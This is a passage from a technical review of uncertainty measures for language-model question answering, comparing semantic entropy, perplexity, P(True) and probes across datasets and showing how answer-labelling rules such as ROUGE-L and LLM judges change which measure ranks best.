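Kuhn and colleagues found that length correction had a large effect on CoQA but none on TriviaQA. They reason that nearly all TriviaQA answers are single words or very short phrases, so dividing by length hardly changes their ranking. CoQA's answers range from "Yes" to whole clauses, so without the correction the measure partly ranks them by length.

Aichberger and colleagues repeated the comparison with the same four sizes of OPT and a stricter ROUGE-L cutoff of 0.5. Length correction raised the AUROC of entropy by between 0.024 and 0.034 on CoQA but lowered it by between 0.013 and 0.018 on TriviaQA.

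Cao and colleagues tested six newer models and scored both the plain probability of the answer and perplexity, its length-corrected form. On Natural Questions, plain probability scored better for all six models, by 0.025 to 0.040, while on TriviaQA the two scores never differed by more than 0.008.

Kuhn and colleagues had suggested that this might happen because dividing by length assumes that longer answers are no less certain than short ones. When the correct answers are typically short, a long answer may itself be a sign of uncertainty, and length correction removes that sign. The ROUGE-L rule used to label answers in the two OPT studies may also contribute, since it penalises long answers.

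### One name for two formulas

Studies that report results for "semantic entropy" do not always calculate the same thing. The formula that Kuhn and colleagues used in practice averages $-\ln p$ over the distinct meanings and counts each meaning once, however common it is. With the shares from the fado example, this gives

$$-\tfrac13(\ln 0.7+\ln 0.2+\ln 0.1)=1.42$$

instead of 0.80, because the single answer "Italy" counts as much as the seven answers that name Portugal.

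Aichberger and colleagues replaced this average with the properly weighted sum. For the largest OPT model, AUROC rose from 0.817 to 0.831 on TriviaQA and from 0.745 to 0.767 on CoQA. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite misconceptions, it rose from 0.438, which is worse than chance, to 0.864. The gain on CoQA is larger than semantic entropy's original lead over length-corrected entropy there. Researchers who use semantic entropy as a baseline therefore need to state which formula they used.

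### Sentence-length answers without CoQA

In their follow-up study, published in *Nature*, Farquhar and colleagues kept TriviaQA, dropped CoQA and added NQ-Open, SQuAD, BioASQ (life-science questions) and SVAMP (arithmetic word problems). They tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models received no supporting text for any question and answered in full sentences averaging 96 characters.

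| Measure | Average AUROC over 30 combinations of model and dataset |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
| Entropy without grouping | 0.691 |
| Probe | 0.687 |

Semantic entropy's lead over ungrouped entropy was about 0.10, much larger than in the OPT study. This fits the method's purpose, since a sentence can be worded in more ways than a name. Semantic entropy's average stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size. P(True) improved with model size, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest that it may become more competitive for very capable models.

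Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change arbitrarily when a model answers the same question again. For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets may name the right form of a protein in one answer and the wrong form in the next. The AUROC scores also include mistakes that a model repeats every time, which semantic entropy cannot detect, so Farquhar and colleagues regard the scores as a lower limit on how well the method detects confabulations.

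Grouping can also overstate a model's uncertainty. When Llama 2 70B was asked for the launch date of the broadcaster BSkyB's digital service, it sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The method groups two answers only if each implies the other, and the year does not imply the full date. It therefore put the answers in different groups and wrongly flagged a confabulation.

### Rankings that change with the dataset and the model

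By 2026 the simplest measure matched semantic entropy on TriviaQA. Cao and colleagues compared 15 measures on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. The models gave short answers, and the sampling measures used five extra answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5. The table gives AUROC for three of the measures.

| Model | TriviaQA: perplexity | TriviaQA: semantic entropy | TriviaQA: P(True) | Natural Questions: perplexity | Natural Questions: semantic entropy | Natural Questions: P(True) |
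|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.868 | 0.826 | 0.533 | 0.697 | 0.743 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.865 | 0.823 | 0.640 | 0.705 | 0.756 | 0.546 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.872 | 0.839 | 0.587 | 0.712 | 0.754 | 0.488 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.856 | 0.832 | 0.739 | 0.760 | 0.800 | 0.680 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.888 | 0.844 | 0.832 | 0.744 | 0.811 | 0.727 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.881 | 0.832 | 0.869 | 0.708 | 0.779 | 0.725 |

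For all six models, perplexity beat semantic entropy on TriviaQA but lost to it on Natural Questions. Each dataset has thousands of questions, so the margin of error on each AUROC is roughly 0.01 for TriviaQA and 0.02 for Natural Questions, too small for chance to explain the pattern. A study that used only one of these datasets would have reached the opposite conclusion if it had used the other.

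The form of the answers probably explains part of the difference. A typical TriviaQA answer is a name with one standard form, so the probability of its words is a fair measure of the model's confidence. Answers to the search queries in Natural Questions can often be worded in several ways, which divides the probability among the different wordings.

The results for Cao and colleagues' own measure support this explanation. The measure adds up the probabilities of tokens that mean the same, such as "TV" and "television", at each step, then multiplies the totals across steps. Its AUROC was higher than that of the plain probability of the answer by 0.032 to 0.057 on Natural Questions but only by 0.011 to 0.022 on TriviaQA. It had the highest AUROC of all 15 measures for every model on TriviaQA and for four of the six on Natural Questions. For Llama 2 7B on Natural Questions, it added 3 seconds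 of computing time, compared with 1,421 for semantic entropy.

The performance of P(True) varies far more from model to model. On TriviaQA it was close to chance for Llama 2 7B, but it beat semantic entropy for the largest Qwen model. Its AUROC rose with size across the three Qwen models, from 0.739 to 0.869, which suggests that size matters. Size cannot be the whole explanation, because P(True) did better on the smallest Qwen model than on all three larger models from other families.

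The performance of confidence stated in words varies similarly. On the single-answer questions in *Why Don't You Know?*, it performed better than semantic entropy for GPT-4.1 but worse for Llama 3.1 8B.

The ranking of the confidence measures changes again when models are given documents. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval Augmented Question Answering*, Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata (2025) gave three models five retrieved passages with each question. The passages may not contain the answer, so a model can go wrong because it lacks the fact or because a passage misleads it. The table again gives AUROC.

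| Model | TriviaQA: perplexity | TriviaQA: semantic entropy | TriviaQA: P(True) | Natural Questions: perplexity | Natural Questions: semantic entropy | Natural Questions: P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

Here P(True), with 20 worked examples in the prompt, was the best of the three measures in every case. Perplexity beat semantic entropy on both datasets for Llama, but not for any other model. Both studies tested Mistral 7B, though in different versions. On TriviaQA, perplexity was better than semantic entropy for Mistral without passages, but worse with them. The studies also differed in their prompts, sampling and labels, so the passages may not be the only reason for the reversal.

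Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata also trained a small model to predict how useful each passage would be to the answering model, and used the highest prediction as the confidence measure. It scored 0.78 to 0.82 on TriviaQA and 0.72 to 0.78 on Natural Questions, about the same as P(True) overall. The measures differed much more on a set of questions about things that do not exist, where the trained model scored 0.80 to 0.82, P(True) 0.62 to 0.68 and semantic entropy only 0.58 to 0.61. A measure that does well on TriviaQA, where every question has an answer, can therefore be close to useless on questions that have no answer.

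A better sampling method can also improve results on one dataset but hardly change them on another. Aichberger and colleagues replaced the word that contributed most to an answer's meaning with a likely alternative and let the model continue from there, rather than sampling answers at random. In the fado example, the method might replace "Portugal" with "Spain". For the largest OPT model, this raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.864 to 0.927 on TruthfulQA, from 0.831 to 0.840 on TriviaQA and from 0.767 to 0.768 on CoQA.

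### Grouping answers by the fact they state

Even on TriviaQA alone, different studies have reported very different scores for semantic entropy.

| Study | Models | Sampled answers per question | AUROC of semantic entropy on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn and colleagues | OPT 30B | 10 | 0.83 |
| Cao and colleagues | Six models, 3B to 14B | 5 | 0.82–0.84 |
| Perez-Beltrachini and Lapata, with passages | Three models, 7B to 9B | 10 | 0.73–0.78 |
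| Hoche and colleagues | Three models of up to 7B | 20 | 0.58 (average) |

Hoche and colleagues argue that the weak point is the step that decides whether two answers mean the same. They tested entailment models on 1,000 pairs of correct answers in which one was much longer than the other, such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." The average similarity score was only 0.29 out of 1. In the fado example, a model with this weakness might put the full sentence about Portugal in a group of its own. Semantic entropy would then rise from 0.80 to 1.09, although none of the answers had changed.

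General-purpose text encoders, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, have the opposite weakness. Hoche and colleagues took correct answers and changed only the key fact, as in "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Madrid". The average similarity between the original and altered answers was 0.91. An encoder would therefore tend to group an answer naming Portugal with one naming Spain, because most of the sentence is the same.

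They propose grouping answers by factual equivalence, which means putting two answers together if they give the same answer to the question. They trained an encoder to do this on answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave to NQ-Open questions. A second language model marked each answer right or wrong. Two right answers to the same question must state the same fact, so training moved them closer together and moved right and wrong answers apart. They then used the encoder in existing measures without changing the measures' formulas.

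With the new encoder, the average AUROC of semantic entropy on TriviaQA rose from 0.577 to 0.840. Two versions of a measure that uses degrees of similarity instead of separate groups both rose to 0.855, from 0.747 and 0.729. The range across all the measures based on comparing answers narrowed from 0.577–0.785 to 0.840–0.855. This is good evidence that the method of comparison matters more than the formula that combines the comparisons. Across all the tests, half of which used questions about images, the new encoder improved the result in 120 of 126 cases. It also reduced comparison time from 1.18 to 0.03 seconds per question.

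However, the size of the gain depends on the low starting point. Cao and colleagues had already obtained 0.82 to 0.84 on TriviaQA with ordinary semantic entropy. They used short answers and a temperature of 0.5, while Hoche and colleagues sampled at 1.0, which produces more varied wording. The improvement would probably be much smaller for short answers, because they contain less wording that could cause errors in the entailment model.

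Unlike ordinary semantic entropy, the method also needs correctness labels for its training data. Every training pair includes at least one right answer, so the encoder is never trained to compare two different wrong answers. Hoche and colleagues report that the encoder correctly groups identical wrong answers, but its training gives it less direct help in separating different ones, such as "Spain" and "Italy".

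*Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) also replaces the entailment model, but with an existing text encoder and a standard clustering method. The encoder reads each answer together with the question, and the clustering method picks one of the answers to represent each group, which makes the groups easy to inspect. In tests on five datasets, including TriviaQA and NQ-Open, removing the entailment model led to limited loss.

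Their method has two weaknesses. It tunes two settings on labelled answers for each combination of model and dataset, so it needs labels too. And as they describe it, the method forms a single group only when all the encoded answers are practically identical. If a model answered "Portugal" five times and "It's Portugal" five times, the method would form at least two groups and report uncertainty, even though all ten answers mean the same thing.

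### Probes trained on TriviaQA

A probe can rely on features of its training data that have little to do with whether the model has learned the answer. If wrong answers in TriviaQA tend to be longer, for example, a probe can score well by detecting length and then fail on a dataset where wrong answers aren't longer. Farquhar and colleagues' probe performed worse when they trained it on one dataset and tested it on another.

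Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, tried to block such shortcuts by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and training the probe to predict whether the added word was appropriate. For the fado question, "Portugal" followed by "True" and "Spain" followed by "False" are both appropriate, and the other two combinations are not. Each answer appears equally often with an appropriate and an inappropriate word, so the probe cannot use the answer's length alone to predict the label.

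The probes were trained on 20,000 TriviaQA questions, with 32 sampled answers to each, and tested on two other datasets without further training: HaluEval, a benchmark for detecting made-up answers, and PopQA, whose questions are mostly about little-known people and things. The table compares the AUROC of these probes with that of ordinary probes trained directly on right and wrong answers.

| Model | Type of probe | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
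|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | With "True" or "False" added | 0.759 | 0.745 | 0.653 |
| | Ordinary | 0.769 | 0.654 | 0.541 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | With "True" or "False" added | 0.687 | 0.710 | 0.678 |
| | Ordinary | 0.752 | 0.694 | 0.642 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | With "True" or "False" added | 0.732 | 0.678 | 0.573 |
| | Ordinary | 0.615 | 0.607 | 0.585 |

The new probes did better than the ordinary probes in five of the six tests on datasets other than TriviaQA. For Gemma and Llama, the ordinary probes did better on TriviaQA, so a researcher who tested only on TriviaQA would have chosen the probe that transfers less well.

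The comparison does not isolate the effect of the labels, because the two types of probe also use activations from different positions. The design also does not rule out every shortcut. These probes are small neural networks that can combine features, so one could learn that "True" is usually appropriate after a short answer and "False" after a long one. Bhandari and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

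These scores also can't be compared with semantic entropy's score of about 0.83. The test set includes at most one right and one wrong answer to each question, and the published counts imply that 31% to 56% of the TriviaQA questions contributed both. For those questions, a measure that gives one number per question can't tell the right answer from the wrong one, whereas a probe can. If every question had contributed both, semantic entropy would have scored exactly 0.5.

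In another experiment, Bhandari and colleagues reduced the number of dimensions in Gemma's activations to see how much information the probe needed. With 32 of the original 2,304 dimensions, the probe kept 82% of its above-chance performance on TriviaQA's quiz questions but only 26% on PopQA's questions about obscure subjects.

Another problem with PopQA is that many of its names refer to more than one person or thing, so a model may ask which one the user means. The matching rule labels all such requests as wrong answers. Bhandari and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 to find these requests and calculated their share of all generated answers.

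| Model | TriviaQA test questions | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.3% | 2.6% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.0% | 6.1% | 21.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 1.3% | 5.8% | 15.6% |

Requests for clarification must make up a larger share of the answers marked wrong than of all answers, because the total also includes right answers. If Llama got a quarter of its PopQA answers right, for example, these requests would make up 29% of its "errors". The probes' training data from TriviaQA contained hardly any such requests, so the probes may appear to fail on PopQA partly because they don't classify these reasonable responses as errors.

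### From short answers to long ones

A high AUROC on TriviaQA or NQ-Open shows that a measure can rank correct answers above incorrect ones when each answer contains one fact. This is also useful evidence about long answers, which are largely made up of such facts. But if nine of the ten facts in a biography are right, a reader cannot tell from a single label or confidence value for the whole text which one to check.

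Sampling whole paragraphs and comparing them does not solve the problem. Farquhar and colleagues point out that when a model rewrites a sentence of a biography, it may describe the person's family in one version and profession in another. The versions differ in meaning, but the model's only uncertainty may be about which fact to mention first.

To measure uncertainty in a long answer, a program first splits the text into separate factual claims. A language model then writes several questions that each claim could answer. The original model gives three short answers to each question, and the program calculates semantic entropy over these answers and the original claim. The claim's uncertainty is the average entropy across its questions.

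Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on biographies that GPT-4 wrote of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. They labelled 150 claims by hand. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than either asking GPT-4 whether a claim was likely to be true or an adapted form of P(True). The claims it kept were also more accurate, but only until the system had rejected about 20% of all claims. With 150 claims, the margin of error on an AUROC is probably about 0.08 either way, and claims from the same biography are not independent.

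The test shows that a measure developed on short answers can work on long ones, but only with several added steps that TriviaQA does not test. The program can miss a claim when it splits the text. The language model can also write a question so vague that several answers are right, which would raise semantic entropy even though the original claim was correct.

Word probability is likely to transfer less well to longer answers. Perplexity did better than semantic entropy on TriviaQA's short answers in Cao and colleagues' tests, but entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning scored about 0.10 lower than semantic entropy when Farquhar and colleagues' models answered in single sentences. The two studies used different models and somewhat different measures, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, the fado example shows why longer text would make word probability less reliable.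 With length correction, six predictable words raised the confidence to 0.90, although the model had only a 50% chance of naming the right country.

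## How labelling errors change the ranking of confidence measures

Confidence measures often differ by only a few hundredths of AUROC, and both word matching and language-model judges mislabel some answers. These errors can change the ranking of the measures, depending on how accurate the answering model is and whether the errors are related to confidence.

### Errors unrelated to confidence

Suppose a labelling rule marks some right answers wrong but never marks a wrong answer right. Let $a$ be the share of the answers labelled wrong that are in fact right. If the errors have nothing to do with confidence, a rejected right answer has higher confidence than an accepted one half of the time. The measured score is then

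$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{measured}}=(1-a)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{true}}+0.5\,a=0.5+(1-a)(\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{true}}-0.5).$$

The table assumes that the rule marks 3% of right answers wrong and that the true AUROC is 0.80.

| Model's accuracy | Wrong answers in 10,000 | Right answers marked wrong | $a$ | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 3,000 | 210 | 6.5% | 0.78 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 270 | 21% | 0.74 |
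| 95% | 500 | 285 | 36% | 0.69 |

The same rule lowers the score by 0.02 for the weakest of these models and by 0.11 for the strongest, because a strong model makes few real errors, so correct answers mislabelled as wrong make up a larger share of its recorded errors.

Santilli and colleagues derive a more general formula that also covers wrong answers marked right. If $b$ is the share of wrong answers among those labelled right, the formula simplifies to $0.5+(1-a-b)(\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{true}}-0.5)$. For 10,000 answers at 95% accuracy, a rule that accepts 3% of wrong answers adds 15 wrong answers to more than 9,200 accepted ones, so $b$ is about 0.2%. Nearly all the distortion comes from rejected right answers when the model is strong, and from accepted wrong answers when its accuracy is 10%.

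*Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* gives a simpler formula for labels that flip at random with probability $p$, in which the measured score is the true score times $(1-2p)$, plus $p$. The formula is correct when half of the model's answers are right. With $p$ at 3%, it lowers a true score of 0.80 to 0.78, but the measured score for a model with 95% accuracy would be 0.69.

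Random errors shrink the scores of all measures by the same proportion, so with unlimited data the ranking would stay the same. With limited data, chance can reverse the ranking more easily because the gaps are smaller. At 95% accuracy, for example, a true gap of 0.05 between two measures shrinks to about 0.03. In *MCQA-Eval*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2025) added random noise to correctness scores and found that it could make the ranking of confidence measures unstable.

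### Errors related to confidence

Errors related to confidence can reverse the order however many questions a study uses. Let $B$ be the probability that a right answer the rule accepts has higher confidence than a right answer it rejects. When the rule rejects few right answers, the measured score is approximately

$$\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{measured}}\approx(1-a)\,\mathrm{AUROC}_{\text{true}}+a\,B.$$

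If labelling errors are unrelated to confidence, $B=0.5$ and the formula reduces to the earlier one. Suppose instead that the rule rejects right answers mostly because they are long. One confidence measure has a true AUROC of 0.85 and ignores length, so its $B$ is 0.5. A second has a true AUROC of 0.75 but gives long answers low confidence, so its $B$ is 0.8. With 95% accuracy and $a$ at 36%, the first measure scores 0.72 and the second 0.77, which reverses their true order. With 70% accuracy and $a$ at 6.5%, they score 0.83 and 0.75, which is the correct order.

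### When rules and measures both depend on length

Santilli and colleagues show that any factor that affects both the labelling errors and the confidence values can distort AUROC in this way. Their main example is length. Long answers tend to get both a low probability and a low ROUGE-L score, so a measure based on the probability of the whole answer can have an inflated AUROC because it predicts which answers the ROUGE-L rule will reject.

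Four models of about 7 billion parameters wrote one brief but complete sentence in answer to each question from TriviaQA, NQ-Open, SQuAD and SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The ranking of eight confidence measures changed across seven kinds of labelling rule. Answer length alone, used as an uncertainty measure, gave the clearest sign of bias. It was competitive when the labels were based on word overlap or the similarity of text encodings, but came last when a language model assigned them.

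To find out which labels to trust, Santilli and colleagues compared the rules' labels with those of four annotators for 450 answers from Qwen 2.5 7B, covering 150 questions each from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and SimpleQA. The annotators decided whether each answer meant the same as the reference, without using their own knowledge. Judgements by a larger Qwen model and scores from AlignScore, a model trained to check whether two texts agree, matched the annotators' labels best, followed by the recall version of ROUGE-L. The ranking of the confidence measures also varied less across these three rules.

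This is good evidence for the labels but only indirect evidence for the ranking, because the annotators labelled one model's answers and the study did not rank the measures by the human labels. The annotators also followed the reference answers, so their labels reproduce any mistakes in the references.

Factors other than length could also affect both a model's confidence and the correctness labels. Santilli and colleagues suggest that rare words could make a model less certain and also reduce overlap with the reference. Probes may have a more direct problem, because a probe trained on correctness labels from one rule can learn that rule's errors. It will probably look better when the same rule is used to label the test.

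### The same answers under two rules

*The Illusion of Progress* reports AUROC for six measures under two sets of labels, one from the 0.3 ROUGE-L rule and one from GPT-4o-mini as judge. The answers and confidence values are the same in both cases, so any difference in AUROC comes from the labels. EigenScore, eRank and LogDet are different summaries of how spread out the model's internal activations are.

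| Measure | Mistral, NQ-Open: ROUGE-L | Mistral, NQ-Open: judge | Mistral, TriviaQA: ROUGE-L | Mistral, TriviaQA: judge | Llama, TriviaQA: ROUGE-L | Llama, TriviaQA: judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.852 | 0.584 | 0.843 | 0.627 | 0.733 | 0.789 |
| Length-corrected entropy | 0.718 | 0.645 | 0.586 | 0.596 | 0.563 | 0.636 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.836 | 0.729 | 0.726 | 0.707 | 0.769 | 0.832 |
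| EigenScore | 0.873 | 0.669 | 0.775 | 0.652 | 0.752 | 0.734 |
| eRank | 0.925 | 0.678 | 0.851 | 0.645 | 0.717 | 0.660 |
| LogDet | 0.628 | 0.508 | 0.843 | 0.606 | 0.604 | 0.509 |

For Mistral, semantic entropy rose from fourth to first on NQ-Open and from fifth to first on TriviaQA when the judge supplied the labels. For Llama on TriviaQA, it ranked first under both labelling rules.

The paper gives the largest fall, from 0.852 to 0.584 for perplexity, as 45.9%, which is the difference divided by the lower score. As a share of the original score, the fall is 31%.

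For the study, people labelled 200 of Mistral's NQ-Open answers. Agreement with their labels was 0.72 for the judge and 0.14 for ROUGE-L. These values fit the published precision and recall only if they are Cohen's kappa. By the same calculation, people marked about 35% of the answers wrong, the judge about 45% and ROUGE-L about 83%.

About a quarter of the answers the judge rejected in this sample were therefore right. Even if random, errors at that rate would reduce a true AUROC of 0.80 to about 0.71. The rate over all of Mistral's answers should be lower, because the sample contains so many disputed cases.

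ROUGE-L made far more errors than the judge. Most of Mistral's scores were higher under ROUGE-L, so these errors must have been related to confidence, because random errors would have pulled every measure's score towards 0.5. But on Llama's TriviaQA answers, three of the six scores were lower under ROUGE-L, as would happen with random errors.

Answer length explains part of this. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral. In another test, the researchers repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers without adding any information. After four repetitions, AUROC under ROUGE-L rose from 0.852 to 0.964 on NQ-Open and from 0.843 to 0.919 on TriviaQA. Perplexity is harder to explain, because its correlation with length was 0.84 for Llama but −0.42 for Mistral.

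Answer length can also help predict real errors. With five example answers in the prompt and labels from the judge, the average length of the sampled answers had a mean AUROC across three datasets of 0.72 for Llama and 0.71 for Mistral, compared with 0.77 and 0.73 for semantic entropy. In Santilli and colleagues' tests, however, length ranked last when a judge labelled the answers.

Different prompts may explain the disagreement. *The Illusion of Progress* instructed its models to be as brief as possible, so a long answer may have been a refusal or a hedge, and the study counted refusals as wrong. Santilli and colleagues asked every model for a full sentence, which leaves less reason for right and wrong answers to differ in length. A correlation with length is therefore not enough to show that a confidence measure is flawed.

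### Choosing a rule that favours a measure

If the ranking depends on the labelling rule, a researcher can make a measure look better by choosing the rule after seeing the results. *Addressing Pitfalls* tested how much this could help 14 measures on CoQA, TriviaQA and SQuAD. The table gives the share of tests in which a measure was among the top three, first with scores averaged over several language-model judges and then with the most favourable rule.

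| Measure | Averaged judges | Most favourable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy without grouping | 0% | 19% |
| Lowest token probability in the answer | 13% | 50% |
| Perplexity | 13% | 44% |
| P(True) | 25% | 38% |
| Length of the answer | 31% | 56% |
| Probability of the whole answer | 38% | 69% |
| Length-corrected semantic entropy | 56% | 67% |

The experiment shows that this is possible but doesn't measure how often researchers do it. A researcher could also get a favourable result by accident, because default settings vary across common software. The usual implementation of BLEU, an overlap score from machine translation, returns zero if either text has fewer than four words, so the answer "Portugal" would get no credit even when the reference answer is "Portugal". ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of words, also gives one-word answers a score of zero.

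A judge that gives graded scores also needs a cutoff for counting an answer as correct. Liu and colleagues took Lin and colleagues' CoQA results and varied only the cutoff, which had been 0.7. One confidence measure, based on how far an answer lies from the centre of the sampled answers, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the cutoff.

*Addressing Pitfalls* proposes using several judges with different models and prompts, calculating AUROC separately with each judge's labels, and averaging the scores. With one judge, the standard deviation of the score was as high as 0.04, which means a margin of about 0.08 either way. Using four judges roughly halved the standard deviation, and using more than ten reduced it little further. All the judging in the study cost about $40.

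The halving of the spread is weaker evidence than it seems. The researchers estimated the spread by averaging scores drawn at random from up to 14 judge runs, and the average of four independent draws always has half the standard deviation of one draw. Averaging protects against an unlucky choice of judge or prompt, but not against an error that all the judges share, such as one caused by a wrong reference answer.

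### How often researchers check their labels

Ilia and Aziz examined how published studies label answers. They searched the archive of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main professional body in language technology, by keyword and found 600 papers from 2020 to March 2026. After reading titles, abstracts and methods, they kept 67, some of which labelled answers in more than one way.

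| How the paper labelled answers | Papers | Share of the 67 |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge | 26 | 39% |
| Word-overlap score | 19 | 28% |
| Exact or approximate matching | 14 | 21% |
| Similarity score from another model | 11 | 16% |
| Not identifiable from the paper | 7 | 10% |
| People | 6 | 9% |

Ilia and Aziz count 61 papers (91%) as automated, and 14 of these (23%) checked the automatic labels against human ones. The 61 include the seven papers whose method they could not identify. Without those seven, 14 of 54 (26%) checked.

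Their list shows no human check for Cao and colleagues' comparison of 15 measures. The papers that did include a check mostly compared labels rather than the resulting rankings. The survey covers only one archive, but Ilia and Aziz found similar practices in a small sample of papers from elsewhere.

### Rankings under human and automatic labels

Ilia and Aziz then tested whether automatic labels reproduce the ranking that human labels give. They used 100 questions from TriviaQA and 200 from *AmbigQA*, half of them ambiguous. Two Llama models (8 and 3 billion parameters) and two Qwen models (7 and 0.5 billion) answered every question. One annotator labelled all 12 sets of answers, and a second labelled two sets from the larger Llama model. The annotators' kappa was 0.88 on its TriviaQA answers and 0.75 on its answers to ambiguous questions.

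They compared these labels with those from exact match, several scores at various cutoffs, and two language-model judges. They graded each rule by F1, the harmonic mean of its precision and recall in recognising correct answers. Good rules scored above 0.7 and poor ones below 0.3.

On the larger Llama model's TriviaQA answers, the good rules included GPT-5.4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B as judges, and ROUGE-L with a cutoff of 0.1. ROUGE-L with the common 0.3 cutoff was only medium, and exact match and BLEU with a cutoff of 0.6 were poor. This version of exact match appears to leave punctuation in place, so "Portugal." would fail, making it stricter than the usual version. The order of the rules varied between the 12 sets, but language-model judges and similarity scores with a suitable cutoff tended to do best on both datasets.

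Ilia and Aziz ranked seven confidence measures by AUROC, first with the human labels and then with each automatic rule. The table shows how the measure that ranked first with the human labels ranked under the automatic rules. Semantic confidence is the share of sampled answers that do not contradict the model's answer. The ranks are averages over the rules in each group, so 1.0 means that the measure ranked first under every rule in the group.

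| Answers | Best measure by human labels | AUROC | Rank under good rules | Rank under medium rules | Rank under poor rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Llama 8B | Stated confidence | 0.92 | 2.3 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| TriviaQA, Llama 3B | Probability of the whole answer | 0.88 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen 7B | Semantic confidence | 0.82 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen 0.5B | Semantic confidence | 0.73 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 5.2 |
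| AmbigQA unambiguous, Llama 8B | Stated confidence | 0.78 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 4.7 |
| AmbigQA unambiguous, Llama 3B | Length-corrected probability | 0.79 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| AmbigQA unambiguous, Qwen 7B | P(True) | 0.84 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| AmbigQA unambiguous, Qwen 0.5B | Length-corrected probability | 0.66 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| AmbigQA ambiguous, Llama 8B | P(True) | 0.79 | 1.4 | 3.3 | 6.4 |
| AmbigQA ambiguous, Llama 3B | Stated confidence | 0.70 | 1.9 | 3.0 | 5.5 |
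| AmbigQA ambiguous, Qwen 7B | P(True) | 0.68 | 1.5 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| AmbigQA ambiguous, Qwen 0.5B | Semantic confidence | 0.71 | 1.5 | No medium rules | 5.2 |

The best confidence measure usually stayed first or second under good labelling rules. Under poor rules it often fell to the lower half of the ranking, and for Qwen 7B on TriviaQA it dropped from first to about sixth. Entropy without grouping was the worst measure for those Qwen answers, with an AUROC of 0.67 by human labels, but poor rules raised its average AUROC to 0.96 and its average rank to 1.3.

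A confidence measure that scores 0.96 when a rule labels the answers and 0.67 when humans label them is mostly predicting which answers the rule will accept. If a strict rule never accepts a wrong answer, an F1 below 0.3 means that it accepts fewer than 18% of the right ones. The answers it accepts are probably the shortest and most standard. A model tends to repeat such answers word for word when sampled, which gives them low entropy.

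### Why the best measures suffer most

Some of the fall would happen even if the labelling errors were random. If a fifth of the answers labelled wrong were right, a measure with a true AUROC of 0.92 would drop to 0.84, one at 0.69 would drop only to 0.65, and one that assigns confidence at random would stay at 0.5. An informative measure loses more because it gives most right answers high confidence, including those the rule rejects, and high confidence in answers labelled wrong lowers its AUROC.

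Part of the pattern also comes from how Ilia and Aziz chose the measures to follow, since a measure in first place can only fall and one in last place can only rise. With 100 answers, the margin of error on an AUROC is about 0.1, so the best of the seven measures probably ranked first partly by chance. Labels from the second annotator and repeated random subsamples gave similar results, but both checks reused the same answers and confidence values.

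Neither of these explanations accounts for the differences between types of measure. In three of the 12 sets, the measure ranked first by human labels was based on word probabilities, and its average rank under poor rules was between 1.2 and 2.1. In the other nine, the top measure was stated confidence, P(True) or semantic confidence, and its average rank under poor rules was between 4.4 and 6.4. All 12 measures started in first place, so that cannot by itself explain why only nine fell so far.

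A bias shared by the labels and some confidence measures is the more likely reason the ranking changes. Word matching accepts answers in a standard wording, and models tend to give such wording a high probability. Stated confidence, P(True) and semantic confidence depend more on what the answer means, so a poor word-matching rule favours measures based on the probability of the wording over these three.

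### Whether a good judge is enough

These studies agree that labelling answers by word matching can change which confidence measure looks best, and that a good language-model judge matches human labels more closely. They disagree about whether accurate labels are enough. Santilli and colleagues recommend using a judge if researchers first compare its labels with human ones on the same task. They expect its remaining errors to be too few to do much harm.

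Ilia and Aziz argue that comparing labels is not enough, because it matters which answers a judge gets wrong. On the larger Llama model's TriviaQA answers, GPT-5.4-mini and ROUGE-L with a cutoff of 0.1 had similar F1 scores, but ROUGE-L's errors seemed to do more harm to stated confidence, and GPT-5.4-mini's to the probability of the whole answer. Even among rules with an F1 between 0.8 and 0.9, some reproduced the human ranking much better than others. Ilia and Aziz therefore advise researchers to label a sample by hand and compare the rankings as well as the labels.

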